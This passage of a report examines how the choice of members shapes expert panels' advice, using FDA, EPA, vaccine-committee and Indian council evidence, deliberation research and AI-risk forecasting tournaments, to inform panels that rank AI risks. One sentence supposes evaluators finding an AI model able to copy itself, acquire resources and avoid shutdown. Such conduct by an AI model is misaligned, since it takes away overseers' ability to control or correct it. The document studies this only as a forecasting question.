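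*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) is the largest such comparison, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Pham-Kanter found that members with financial ties only to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor as members with no ties. If a member without ties had a 50 percent chance of favoring the sponsor, a member with such ties would have about a 60 percent chance. Members who sat on advisory boards only for the sponsor had almost five times the odds of members without ties, which would raise 50 percent to about 83 percent. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not vote measurably differently from members without ties.

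Ties to several firms may cancel out, because a vote for one client's new drug may hurt another client. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2016) found a result consistent with this explanation. Members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to favor the sponsor than members without ties. Experts in wide demand may also feel freer to disappoint any one company. But the payments might not be the cause, since a company is likely to invite doctors who already think well of its drug onto its advisory board. Voting records cannot show which explanation is right, but in either case a candidate's ties would help someone choosing members predict how that candidate will vote.

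Even a real difference between members may have little effect on a committee's decisions. On average, between 13 and 14 members voted on each question. Replacing one member without ties with one tied only to the sponsor would add about a tenth of a vote, and replacing them with a member of the sponsor's advisory board would add about a third of a vote. These estimates leave out any influence the new member has on colleagues during the discussion.

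Other studies of these committees conflict. An author of a 2006 study, testifying for the American consumer group CSPI (2024), described the relationship it found between members' financial ties and their votes as "small". Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence about committee members. The evidence was much more consistent for public speakers at the meetings. Those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favorable testimony.

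Cooper and Riskind (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that the relationship between members' conflicts of interest and their votes depends on how a conflict is defined. Members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition, but less likely under a broader one. Members' expertise predicted their votes better. After Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts, the committees' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose. Kyle and Camara point out in *Experts and Financial Ties* that people with ties to industry may also know the most about the subject. Removing one kind of member may therefore change a panel's makeup in other ways too.

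The official description of a seat can also be misleading. FDA drug committees usually include a patient representative and a consumer representative. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 percent of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy organization that received money from drug companies, and at 11 percent the money came from the sponsor. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties affected votes.

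### What doctors' panels suggest about AI panels

If AI specialists behave like doctors, they will favor the remedies they work on. A researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models would recommend inspecting them, while a security engineer would recommend tighter control over who can use the models. This would affect which actions the panel recommends more than how it ranks the risks. Hutchings and Raine's finding about performance criteria suggests that employees of AI companies would also be more critical of safety tests their employers would have to pass.

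It is less clear whether a mixed AI panel would be more conservative. In medicine, being conservative means operating on fewer patients. An AI panel that was equally reluctant to endorse remedies would recommend fewer restrictions on AI, which many people would consider less cautious.

The analogy with surgeons is weaker for ranking risks, because specialists in a risk are not judging a procedure they perform themselves. A virologist might rate AI-aided bioweapons as especially dangerous after years of thinking about epidemics, or as less dangerous because they know the practical obstacles to making a weapon. Saeri and colleagues raised both possibilities about the experts in their Delphi study. Specialty and prior opinion are also harder to separate among AI safety researchers, who are more likely than surgeons to have chosen their field because of a view they already held about its subject.

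Medical panels also usually have better evidence. Carpenter and colleagues thought their findings would probably apply to other conditions with unclear causes, but perhaps not to conditions that doctors understand well. Saeri and colleagues' experts likewise disagreed most about risks with no track record.

Doctors on these panels also judge each scenario separately, so they never have to put one patient ahead of another. Gilhooly, Chazapis and Moonesinghe (2020), in *Prioritisation of quality indicators for elective perioperative care*, came closer to testing priorities. They asked 63 surgeons, anesthetists, physicians, nurses and lay representatives to rate the importance of 139 possible measures of the quality of surgical care. The participants rated 95 as high priority and none as low. Gilhooly and colleagues suspected that leaflets in other languages did poorly partly because only eight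 participants were lay representatives, but they did not compare lay and clinical ratings.

A public health panel deciding which threats to tackle first would be a closer match for a body that ranks AI risks. But when Fretheim and colleagues searched in 2006, they found no studies of whether a panel's makeup affects public health recommendations.

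## What happens when seats are reserved or members replaced?

Whoever chose the doctors on each medical panel may have picked them for their views. In rural India, by contrast, a rotation rule decided which village councils had to have a woman as head, so researchers could see how a council's priorities changed when nobody had picked its leader to change those priorities.

### Reserved headships in Indian villages

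In 1993, a constitutional amendment gave India's village councils more control over public money and required states to reserve a third of council headships for women. Each council covers about 10,000 people in several villages and pays for things like wells, roads and irrigation. Officials chose which headships to reserve by listing a district's councils by an old administrative number and taking every third one. The number was unrelated to what villagers wanted, so the choice was effectively random.

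Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004), in *Women as Policy Makers*, surveyed 161 councils in Birbhum, a district of West Bengal, and 100 hamlets in Udaipur, a much poorer district of Rajasthan. Women held reserved headships in 54 of the councils and 40 of the hamlets. They held only 6.5 percent of unreserved headships in Birbhum and 1.7 percent in Udaipur. In the 1991 census, the places that later had reserved headships did not differ significantly from the others.

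Chattopadhyay and Duflo measured what men and women wanted by recording the requests each group had made to their council in the previous six months. Drinking water accounted for 31 percent of women's requests for public works in West Bengal and 17 percent of men's. In Rajasthan the figures were 54 and 43 percent. Women asked about roads slightly more often than men did in West Bengal, where women did much of the paid roadwork, but less often in Rajasthan, where men traveled to find work and women rarely went far.

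Under women's reserved headships, spending moved toward what women had asked for:

| Outcome | Reserved for a woman | Not reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking-water facilities built or repaired per village, West Bengal | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| Drinking-water facilities built or repaired per hamlet, Rajasthan | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Villages with roads in good condition, West Bengal | 41% | 23% |
| Hamlets with roads in good condition, Rajasthan | 90% | 98% |
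| Councils with an informal school, West Bengal | 67% | 82% |

Water facilities increased by more than half under women heads in both states, though these estimates are imprecise. In West Bengal, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about one facility per village to about 17. Roads were better under women heads in the state where women asked for them more than men did, and worse in the state where women asked for them less. This result is harder to attribute to women heads simply being more energetic, or better at getting money from the state, because roads should then have improved in both places. Irrigation did not fit the pattern, because men in West Bengal asked for it far more often than women did, but councils headed by women built about as much of it as the others.

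The women heads more likely made these changes because they themselves wanted what most women in their district wanted than because they listened more carefully to other women. Chattopadhyay and Duflo tested the second explanation by checking whether women heads responded more strongly to each village's particular requests, and found that they did not.

The women also differed from male heads in other ways. In West Bengal they had about three years less schooling and came from poorer families, and 43 percent had help from their spouse, compared with 13 percent of heads elsewhere. None had been head before. But the results barely changed when Chattopadhyay and Duflo compared them with heads who were also new to the job, heads who would lose it at the next election because of the rotation, or heads from the same disadvantaged castes and tribes.

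This experiment tested the effect of who leads a council, and provides much less evidence about its ordinary members. West Bengal had already reserved a third of ordinary council seats for women in 1993, but after that year's election women led only 196 of 3,324 councils, which disappointed observers because the head held the real power. Councils decide by majority vote and the head has no veto, but the head is the only member who works there full-time. The experiment is therefore closer to choosing a different chair than to adding one woman to a panel of twelve, which is unlikely to have effects this large.

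Later studies suggest the effect is real but does not appear everywhere. *Unappreciated Service* (Duflo and Topalova, 2004) used a survey of many more Indian states and again found more drinking-water facilities under women's reserved headships, although residents were less satisfied with the service. *Tokenism or Agency?* (Ban and Rao, 2008) studied four southern states and found that women in reserved headships did not, on average, do more for women's needs than other heads. The women performed better in villages where the upper castes were less dominant. Reserving a seat may therefore have little effect where other people can keep the woman who holds it from using its powers.

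### The American panel on air pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles in the air, which can travel deep into the lungs. A permanent committee of seven scientists advises it on the limits, and the committee used to get help from a larger panel of specialists on each pollutant. In October 2018 the EPA dismissed the particulate panel of about two dozen experts and left the work to the committee. The agency wanted to finish its review by the end of 2020, and the law requires only the seven-member committee. The Trump administration had appointed all seven members, and none was an epidemiologist, although the case for a tighter limit rested largely on epidemiology.

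In April 2019 the committee told the EPA that the evidence was too broad for its members, or for any seven people, and asked for either the old panel or a new one with similar expertise. The EPA instead supplied a pool of a dozen consultants, who answered the members' questions in writing.

In October 2019 most of the dismissed experts met on their own, hosted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. They reviewed the same EPA draft as the official committee and advised lowering the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic meter of air to between 8 and 10. They later made their case in *The Need for a Tighter Particulate-Matter Air-Quality Standard* (Frey and colleagues, 2020).

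The official committee could not agree. Some members thought recent studies called the limit of 12 into question. Others doubted that these studies showed particles causing deaths at such low levels, and wanted to keep the limit. The EPA kept it in December 2020.

After the change of president, the EPA's new head, Michael Regan, dismissed all seven members in March 2021, saying a reset would get the agency the best scientific advice. He then appointed a new committee and a new particulate panel. The new committee's chair, Lianne Sheppard, had belonged to the group that met on its own in 2019, and that group's chair, Christopher Frey, took a senior job at the EPA. In March 2022 every committee member agreed that 12 was too high. A majority advised 8 to 10, the same range as the dismissed experts, and a minority advised 10 to 11.

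The EPA set the limit at 9 in February 2024, but rejected the majority's advice to also tighten a separate daily limit. The second Trump administration dismissed this committee too, in January 2025, and that November asked a federal court to strike down the limit of 9.

The two meetings of 2019 come close to a test with parallel panels. Both groups judged the same pollutant from the same draft within a few months of each other, and only the group with epidemiologists agreed on a tighter limit. However, the experts had a reason to show that the EPA was wrong to dismiss them, and people who strongly favored a tighter limit may have been more eager to attend. The agreement between the 2019 and 2022 groups is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because some of the same people were involved and more studies had appeared in between.

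### The American vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the US government on who should receive which vaccines and when. American insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends free of charge, so its votes can affect what patients pay. On June 9, 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members. He said the committee was full of conflicts of interest and had become a rubber stamp for vaccines, and that replacing everyone would restore public trust.

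After medical groups led by the American Academy of Pediatrics sued, federal judge Brian Murphy described the new committee's votes in his *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). In June 2025 it voted to stop the use of thimerosal, a preservative, in flu vaccines. In September it voted to stop routinely recommending COVID-19 vaccines and instead have each patient decide with a doctor or other health professional.

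In December the committee voted 8 to 3 that when a mother tests negative for hepatitis B, parents should decide individually whether their baby gets the vaccine, including the dose at birth. The government had previously recommended the birth dose for nearly all newborns. Supporters argued that these babies face little risk. Critics replied that tests miss some infections and that babies can catch the virus from other people at home.

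The government gave a broader reason when it defended a later, larger cut to the list of routine childhood vaccines in its *Defendants Response to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It had compared the American schedule with those of 20 similar countries, some of which achieve very high vaccination rates without requiring vaccination. It argued that a shorter list of vaccines that nearly all these countries recommend would win back parents' trust and raise uptake of the most important ones. Insurance would still cover the vaccines taken off the list.

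### How the court applied the fair-balance law

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires committees to be balanced in their points of view and in terms of "the functions to be performed", which means that a committee's members must be suited to its task. The law gives no formula for this balance. In a 2020 case about whether the EPA could bar scientists with EPA grants from its committees, a federal appeals court held that judges may enforce the requirement but that agencies can strike many different balances. In a clearer case that year, a court ruled against a commission on policing whose members were all current or former law enforcement officials.

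The medical groups argued that 10 of the vaccine committee's 14 members at the time held anti-vaccine views. The government replied that the law concerns members' jobs and backgrounds, not their opinions, and that even a 10-to-4 split would be within an agency's discretion. It also denied that the members opposed vaccines, pointing out that they had continued to recommend them. It added that all the members had doctorates and many had relevant experience.

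Murphy based his ruling of March 16, 2026 mainly on the members' expertise. The committee's charter says that members must know about immunization or have expertise in using, researching or assessing vaccines. He found that six of the 13 members whose appointments were in dispute appeared to have no such expertise, and that three appeared to have too little. One of the three was a professor of operations management at MIT whom the government had presented as an expert in vaccine safety. Murphy found only two papers by him about vaccines, both very recent.

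How Kennedy chose the members also weakened the government's case. The appointment process normally took about two years and began with an open call for candidates. Kennedy made his first appointments two days after the dismissals, and Murphy calculated that the whole search could have taken no more than four months. He concluded that the medical groups would probably win their case. He suspended the 13 appointments and all of the new committee's votes until a final decision. He refused to remove only some members, because that would have meant choosing a committee himself.

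Murphy did not decide whether Kennedy had improperly influenced the committee, or how many skeptics a balanced committee could have. A health secretary who found 17 well-qualified vaccine specialists with similar doubts, and followed the usual procedure, might therefore satisfy this reading of the law. The fair-balance requirement can stop an appointer from filling a technical committee with people from other fields, but it leaves considerable room to choose qualified people for their views.

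Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that the government appealed only the suspension of the 13 members. At a hearing on October 6, 2026, the government's lawyer said that the committee could not meet because a court might block any new appointments too. The appeals court's chief judge said that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to suspend the appointments. The committee had not met since Murphy's ruling and had canceled two meetings.

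### What the three cases can and cannot show

Only the Indian study separates the effect of who held a seat from the intentions of those who chose that person. The rotation determined where the leader had to be a woman, though villagers and councilors still chose which woman.

The effect of the members Kennedy chose is especially hard to separate from his own intentions. In May 2025, while the old committee was still in place, he ended the recommendation that pregnant women and healthy children receive COVID-19 vaccines. In January 2026, his department cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without consulting the new committee, a change that Murphy also suspended. So policy was moving in the same direction whether or not the new members were involved. Their votes show what a committee chosen by Kennedy would recommend, but not how much vaccine policy would have changed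 if he had kept the old one.

We cannot conclude that the members made no difference. Three of the 11 who voted on hepatitis B opposed the change even though Kennedy had appointed them, and if three more had voted no, it would have failed 6 to 5. A committee drawn at random from American vaccine specialists would very probably have kept the birth dose, since the medical groups that sued had strongly supported it. We cannot tell whether the new members voted differently because they knew less about vaccines, already had doubts about them or wanted to please Kennedy.

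The air pollution case is better evidence because the two groups of 2019 considered the same question and the same draft. But one administration had chosen the official committee, and an earlier one had chosen most of the dismissed experts. Each may have looked for scientists who shared its general attitude to regulation. The later dismissals have the same problem, because the advice on the limit changed with the committee, but the committee changed because a new president had taken office.

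Both parties' willingness to dismiss whole committees suggests that they expected different members to give different advice. Their expectation is informative because officials see a committee's work closely, and dismissing scientists hurts them politically. But a dismissal can also please supporters or delay unwelcome advice, so officials might find it useful even if the new members ended up agreeing with the old ones.

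The American committees also had a narrower task than ranking AI risks. They had to say how strict a particle limit should be or which babies should get a vaccine, and never had to weigh air pollution against infectious disease. The Indian councils did have to choose among competing needs with a limited budget, but these were familiar things like wells and roads, whose value villagers could judge from experience. Some of the most serious AI risks have no track record.

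## Does discussion shrink or widen the differences members bring?

Members of a body usually talk before they decide. If each member learned everything the others knew, the choice of members would matter much less, as long as someone in the group knew each relevant fact. Psychologists and political scientists have measured for decades how far real discussions fall short of this. Since 2022, researchers have also organized long debates about AI risk and recorded who changed their mind.

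### What only one member knows

Suppose three people must award a single research grant to address either voice-cloning fraud or AI-aided attacks on water supplies. They could consider five equally good reasons, three for choosing fraud and two for choosing water. Everyone knows both reasons for water, but each member knows only one of the reasons for fraud, and each knows a different one. Each member therefore arrives preferring water, with two reasons for it and one for fraud. If they shared everything they knew, they would count three reasons for fraud and two for water.

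*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced a task that psychologists call a hidden profile, because no member can see the better choice alone. Groups of four students chose among three invented candidates for student president, one of whom had clearly more good qualities than the others. When every student read the full descriptions, 83 percent of groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each student saw only some of the best candidate's strengths. The four still had all the information between them, but no more than about a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate. They tended to pick whoever had been most popular before the discussion.

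Arithmetic explains part of this shared-information bias, the tendency of groups to discuss what all members already know and neglect what only one knows. Suppose anyone who knows a reason has a 40 percent chance of mentioning it. A reason that all three members know goes unmentioned only if all three fail to bring it up, so it has a 78 percent chance of coming up (1 − 0.6³), compared with 40 percent for a reason that only one member knows. The three reasons for choosing fraud, each known to only one member, would all come up in only about 6 percent of meetings (0.4³).

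Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best choice than groups whose members all had full information. They also mentioned far more shared facts than unshared ones, a difference of two standard deviations. It made no difference whether they met in person or communicated by computer.

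Researchers designed these experiments so that the unshared facts would reverse the group's decision, and groups did badly under those conditions. Nobody knows how often this happens on real AI panels. But groups tend to overlook knowledge that only one member has, as when a power-grid engineer is the only one of twelve panel members who knows about data centers' electricity use.

A mix of prior views seems to help groups decide well. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment that gave a hidden-profile task to 135 groups of three. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began in disagreement did better, even if nobody favored the right candidate at first, mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensively. An appointer who picks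 twelve people with different specialties but the same opinion may therefore lose much of the benefit of those specialties.

### Groups that start out on the same side

Discussion can also push like-minded people further in the direction they already lean, a tendency called group polarization. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie demonstrated it with ordinary citizens in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They brought together about 60 people in Colorado, half from Boulder, a liberal city, and half from Colorado Springs, a conservative one. They screened out people who did not fit their city's political reputation and formed ten groups, most with six members.

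Each person privately rated three proposals: an international treaty on global warming, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples. The groups then discussed each proposal and tried to agree, and afterward each person privately rated the proposals again. The liberals became more liberal on all three, and the conservatives more conservative. Many of the conservatives had begun fairly neutral about the climate treaty and ended firmly against it. Opinions became more similar within each group and more different between the two cities.

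Discussion may make like-minded groups more extreme because members hear many new arguments for their side and few against it. People may also want to be at least as committed as the other members, or grow more confident when others agree. If the same happened on AI panels, discussion would make a group of worried safety researchers more worried and a group of relaxed engineers more relaxed, which would increase the effect of who was appointed.

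But the Colorado groups talked without a moderator or balanced briefing papers, both of which deliberative polls provide. Organizers of these polls invite a random sample of the public, divide it into small groups, and let the participants question experts from competing sides. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) examined 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue from 21 such polls. They found no general tendency toward polarization. If anything, opinions became slightly more moderate.

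Deliberative polls also mix people with different views, so this comparison doesn't show that moderators and briefings made the difference. In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) separated the two explanations by randomly assigning Finns with clear views on immigration to like-minded or mixed groups and giving every group background information and a moderator. The like-minded groups didn't polarize, and opponents of immigration who talked with each other became more favorable to it. In *Do Discussions in Like-Minded Groups Necessarily Lead to More Extreme Opinions?*, Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) let some like-minded groups talk without discussion rules, and those groups became more extreme.

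A good procedure can therefore prevent some of the harm of a lopsided membership. But someone has to decide what counts as a balanced briefing, and on a government panel this is often the secretariat. An appointer who chose like-minded members may not want to give them the other side's best arguments.

### Who speaks, and who listens

Members with equal votes don't necessarily get an equal hearing. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) set up 94 five-person groups for *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, with zero to five women in each. Each group had to choose a rule for sharing out money that its members would earn in a later task, including whether to guarantee a minimum income. The researchers randomly assigned each group to decide either by majority vote or unanimously.

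Women in the mixed groups spoke less than three-quarters as much as men on average, but the gap depended on the number of women and the decision rule. Under majority rule, women took an equal share of the speaking time only when they held four of the five seats. Under unanimity, women in a small minority spoke roughly in proportion to their numbers. This is probably because a group that needs everyone's consent has to find out what its quietest member thinks, while a majority can ignore her. Unanimity wasn't always better for women, though, because it also protected men when they were in the minority.

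The number of women also affected what the groups talked about. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert (2014), in *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?*, found that in groups with many women that decided by majority rule, both women and men talked more about children, families and the poor, and the groups chose more generous minimum incomes. A panel with two women among its twelve members might therefore differ little from an all-male one, even if women would raise different risks than men with the same expertise.

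Members can also affect their colleagues without saying anything. Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, showed 29 six-person mock juries a video of the trial of a Black man accused of sexual assault. Some juries were all white, while others had four white and two Black members. The mixed juries deliberated longer than the all-white ones (about 50 minutes, compared with 38), mentioned more facts from the trial (about 30, compared with 26), and made fewer factual errors (about four, compared with seven).

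Part of this difference came from white jurors, who cited more facts and made fewer errors in mixed juries than in all-white ones. Even before deliberation, about a third of the white jurors in mixed juries thought the defendant guilty, compared with about half of the jurors in all-white juries. The study had only 29 juries, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. The men's reaction to female colleagues on the Italian and Spanish promotion committees also shows that mixed groups do not always make people more open-minded.

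Status can affect a discussion in similar ways, which is one reason Saeri and colleagues kept the experts in their Delphi study anonymous.

### Four months of argument about extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was much closer to the discussions an AI panel would have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that it ran from June to October 2022 and involved 169 people. Eighty were experts, including 32 on AI and others on nuclear war, biological threats and climate change. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions across many subjects.

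In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, who led the research, described its design. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Next the organizers merged these teams, and finally each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them. They also voted for the teammates who had written the most useful comments, and the winners received cash prizes.

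The AI experts initially put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 0.5 percent. By the end, the experts' estimate had fallen to 3 percent and the superforecasters' to 0.38 percent. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts still thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

Even this modest convergence may not be due to persuasion. Karger warned that the experts might have been reacting to the news, and that the usual significance test assumes independent forecasts, which these were not. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts left first, the later figure could be lower even if nobody changed their mind.

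The two groups agreed more on ranking than on probability. Both considered AI more likely to cause extinction than any other single source in the tournament. Nuclear experts gave nuclear war a 0.5 percent chance of causing extinction, and superforecasters gave it 0.07 percent. A panel drawn from either group could have ranked AI as the top extinction risk, although the superforecasters would have felt much less urgency. Participants were not asked to weigh extinction against present harms. If they had been, a low estimate might well have moved AI catastrophe down the list.

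The experts and superforecasters also gave almost the same estimate, about 0.004 percent, for the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids. Scientists can use millions of years of data to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth. As in the Delphi study, people disagreed more about risks with no such track record.

Karger mainly concluded that people rarely give up strongly held beliefs. He described exchanges in which an expert cited a philosopher's estimate of the risk and a superforecaster replied that this was one person's opinion, not evidence. The format may have made persuasion harder. Participants typed on an online platform, with no calls and no moderator to identify exactly where they disagreed. Several later said they were putting in less effort by the time the two groups met.

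Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will find out who was right for decades. If participants had carefully weighed each new argument, their views should have moved closer together. As evidence, the researchers report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried others were.

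### Skeptics and worried experts in pairs

Critics of the tournament suspected that many participants had never properly engaged with the other side. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller follow-up in April and May 2023 using adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and identify evidence that would change their minds.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1 percent in the tournament. The concerned participants were specialists in AI or AI safety. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median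 concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, and both had to summarize the other's position.

Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a better understanding of a point about past extinctions. The project had no comparison group that followed the news without talking to opponents, so it is hard to attribute even the small overall change to discussion.

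Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked each side to give the best three arguments for both positions, and each side's account of its opponents' arguments closely matched what the opponents had written. Concerned participants knew that skeptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, and skeptics knew that concerned participants thought nobody had worked out how to make an advanced AI system reliably pursue human goals. Still, people may be able to repeat an argument without understanding why others find it convincing.

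The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides together. In one of the best candidates, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. By the participants' own estimates, knowing whether this happened would close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant. The skeptics said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, but they thought the finding very unlikely.

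The two groups disagreed more about the timing of AI's effects than about the effects themselves. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance of extinction or another severe outcome, such as a halving of the human population, within the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30 percent. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450.

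These dates reflected different starting assumptions. The skeptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been disastrous for less intelligent ones. Field found similar clusters of beliefs among AI experts. Experts who saw future AI as a tool without its own goals also tended to think that we could always switch it off and that others overstated catastrophic risks. A colleague who refutes one of these beliefs still has the others to answer.

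*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, also traces the disagreement mainly to beliefs about how the world works. About 40 percent of the root disagreements over existential risk concerned causes and effects, and 26 percent concerned forecasts. Both kinds of claim were much more common among the root disagreements than among the arguments' premises in general, while moral judgments were no more common. If that is right, evidence could in principle settle much of the dispute, though some of that evidence would arrive only after a panel had reported.

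In other fields, adversarial collaborators can often run an experiment together, but even then they seldom convert one another. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the scholars surveyed reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 percent said that nobody's had, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

### Newcomers move more than specialists

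No known study has repeated the tournament or the adversarial collaboration with newer AI systems. But an event at Harvard in March 2026 suggests that people with less settled views behave differently. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk by Soares, who runs an AI safety institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the 13-minute talk, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions.

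Attendees twice estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if nobody restrained the companies developing it. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven broad ranges. The average rose by only 6 points, and 61 percent of attendees gave the same answer both times. Nine of the 15 attendees who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

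Before the event, newcomers and experts gave similar estimates. Afterward, people who had known less tended to give higher ones, so the event created a difference between the groups. We don't know whether a skeptical speaker would have moved the newcomers equally far in the other direction. The attendees had also chosen to come to a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with it. Still, the results suggest that whoever first briefs a panel of citizens or ministers new to AI could strongly influence it.

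The wording of briefing papers can matter even more. When Karger's team asked several hundred members of the public about the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100, their median estimate was 2 percent. The team then showed them a page listing the known probabilities of some rare events and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower, which was a far larger change than four months of debate had produced among the experts. The second figure isn't necessarily better, since Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some people had simply picked the lowest number on the list.

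### How far talk can correct an unbalanced membership

Discussion is most likely to make up for an unbalanced membership when at least one member knows the facts the others lack. The chair can improve the odds by telling the group what each member's area of expertise is. *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion* (Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum, 1995) found that groups discussed more unshared information when the experimenters had done this. Announcing expertise doesn't help with a fact that no member knows, although a panel can call outside witnesses if it realizes that something is missing.

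Discussion seems to narrow differences much less when members estimate the probability of unprecedented events. Imagine one panel with nine concerned members and three skeptics, and another with six of each, where everyone holds the median view of their side in the adversarial collaboration. Before discussion, the panels' average estimates of the chance of catastrophe would be 18.8 and 12.6 percent. If everyone then moved as much as the real participants did, the averages would be 15.0 and 10.1 percent. The difference due to membership would shrink only from 6.2 to 5.0 percentage points, even if discussion caused all of the movement.

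Members of real panels may change their views more than these participants did, because Rosenberg and colleagues deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly. People with milder or less settled views would probably shift more. But panelists with a public reputation on AI risk might shift less, since the study's participants could change their minds anonymously. A change of mind among their own peers was one of the events that would have changed participants' minds most. This suggests that someone appointed to represent a school of thought may wait for others in that school to change their views first.

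Such a panel might still agree on what to do. One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent chance of AI killing most of humanity as to a 25 percent chance, since both were far too high. Karger also suspected that the two sides might support many of the same policies, such as making AI companies liable for harm, but neither project tested this.

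## How does the counting rule turn membership into a ranking?

When members still disagree after discussing the evidence, a body needs a way to combine their views into one list. It might average their scores, count votes, look for wording that everyone accepts, or let the chair decide. The rule affects how many seats a group needs for its priorities to become the body's.

### Shares and tipping points

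Suppose each member scores every risk, and the body ranks the risks by their average (mean) score. If the members come from several groups, the panel's mean for a risk depends on each group's share of the seats and that group's own mean:

panel mean = (A's share × A's mean) + (B's share × B's mean) + …

For example, if eight engineers give fraud an average of 3 and four lawyers give it 4.5, the panel's mean is 3.5.

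The same formula shows when a change in the share of seats reverses the order of two risks. Suppose group A scores risk r higher than risk s by *a* points on average, while group B scores s higher than r by *b* points. If A holds a share *p* of the seats and B holds the rest, r leads s by *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*. Risk r therefore ranks above s when *p* is greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*).

If safety researchers score loss of control 1 point above job loss, and economists score job loss half a point above loss of control, the two risks tie when safety researchers hold 0.5/1.5, or one third, of the seats. On a panel of twelve, that is four seats. Five safety researchers would put loss of control first, even though economists held the other seven seats.

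A group with strong preferences therefore needs fewer seats than a group with mild preferences, which gives members a reason to exaggerate. If the safety researchers claimed a gap of 2 points, the tipping point would fall to one fifth, and three of them would be enough.

Replacing one economist with one safety researcher changes the gap between the two risks by (*a* + *b*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of members. That is 0.125 points on a panel of 12 and 0.015 on a panel of 100. One replacement can reverse the order of the risks only if the gap was already smaller than that.

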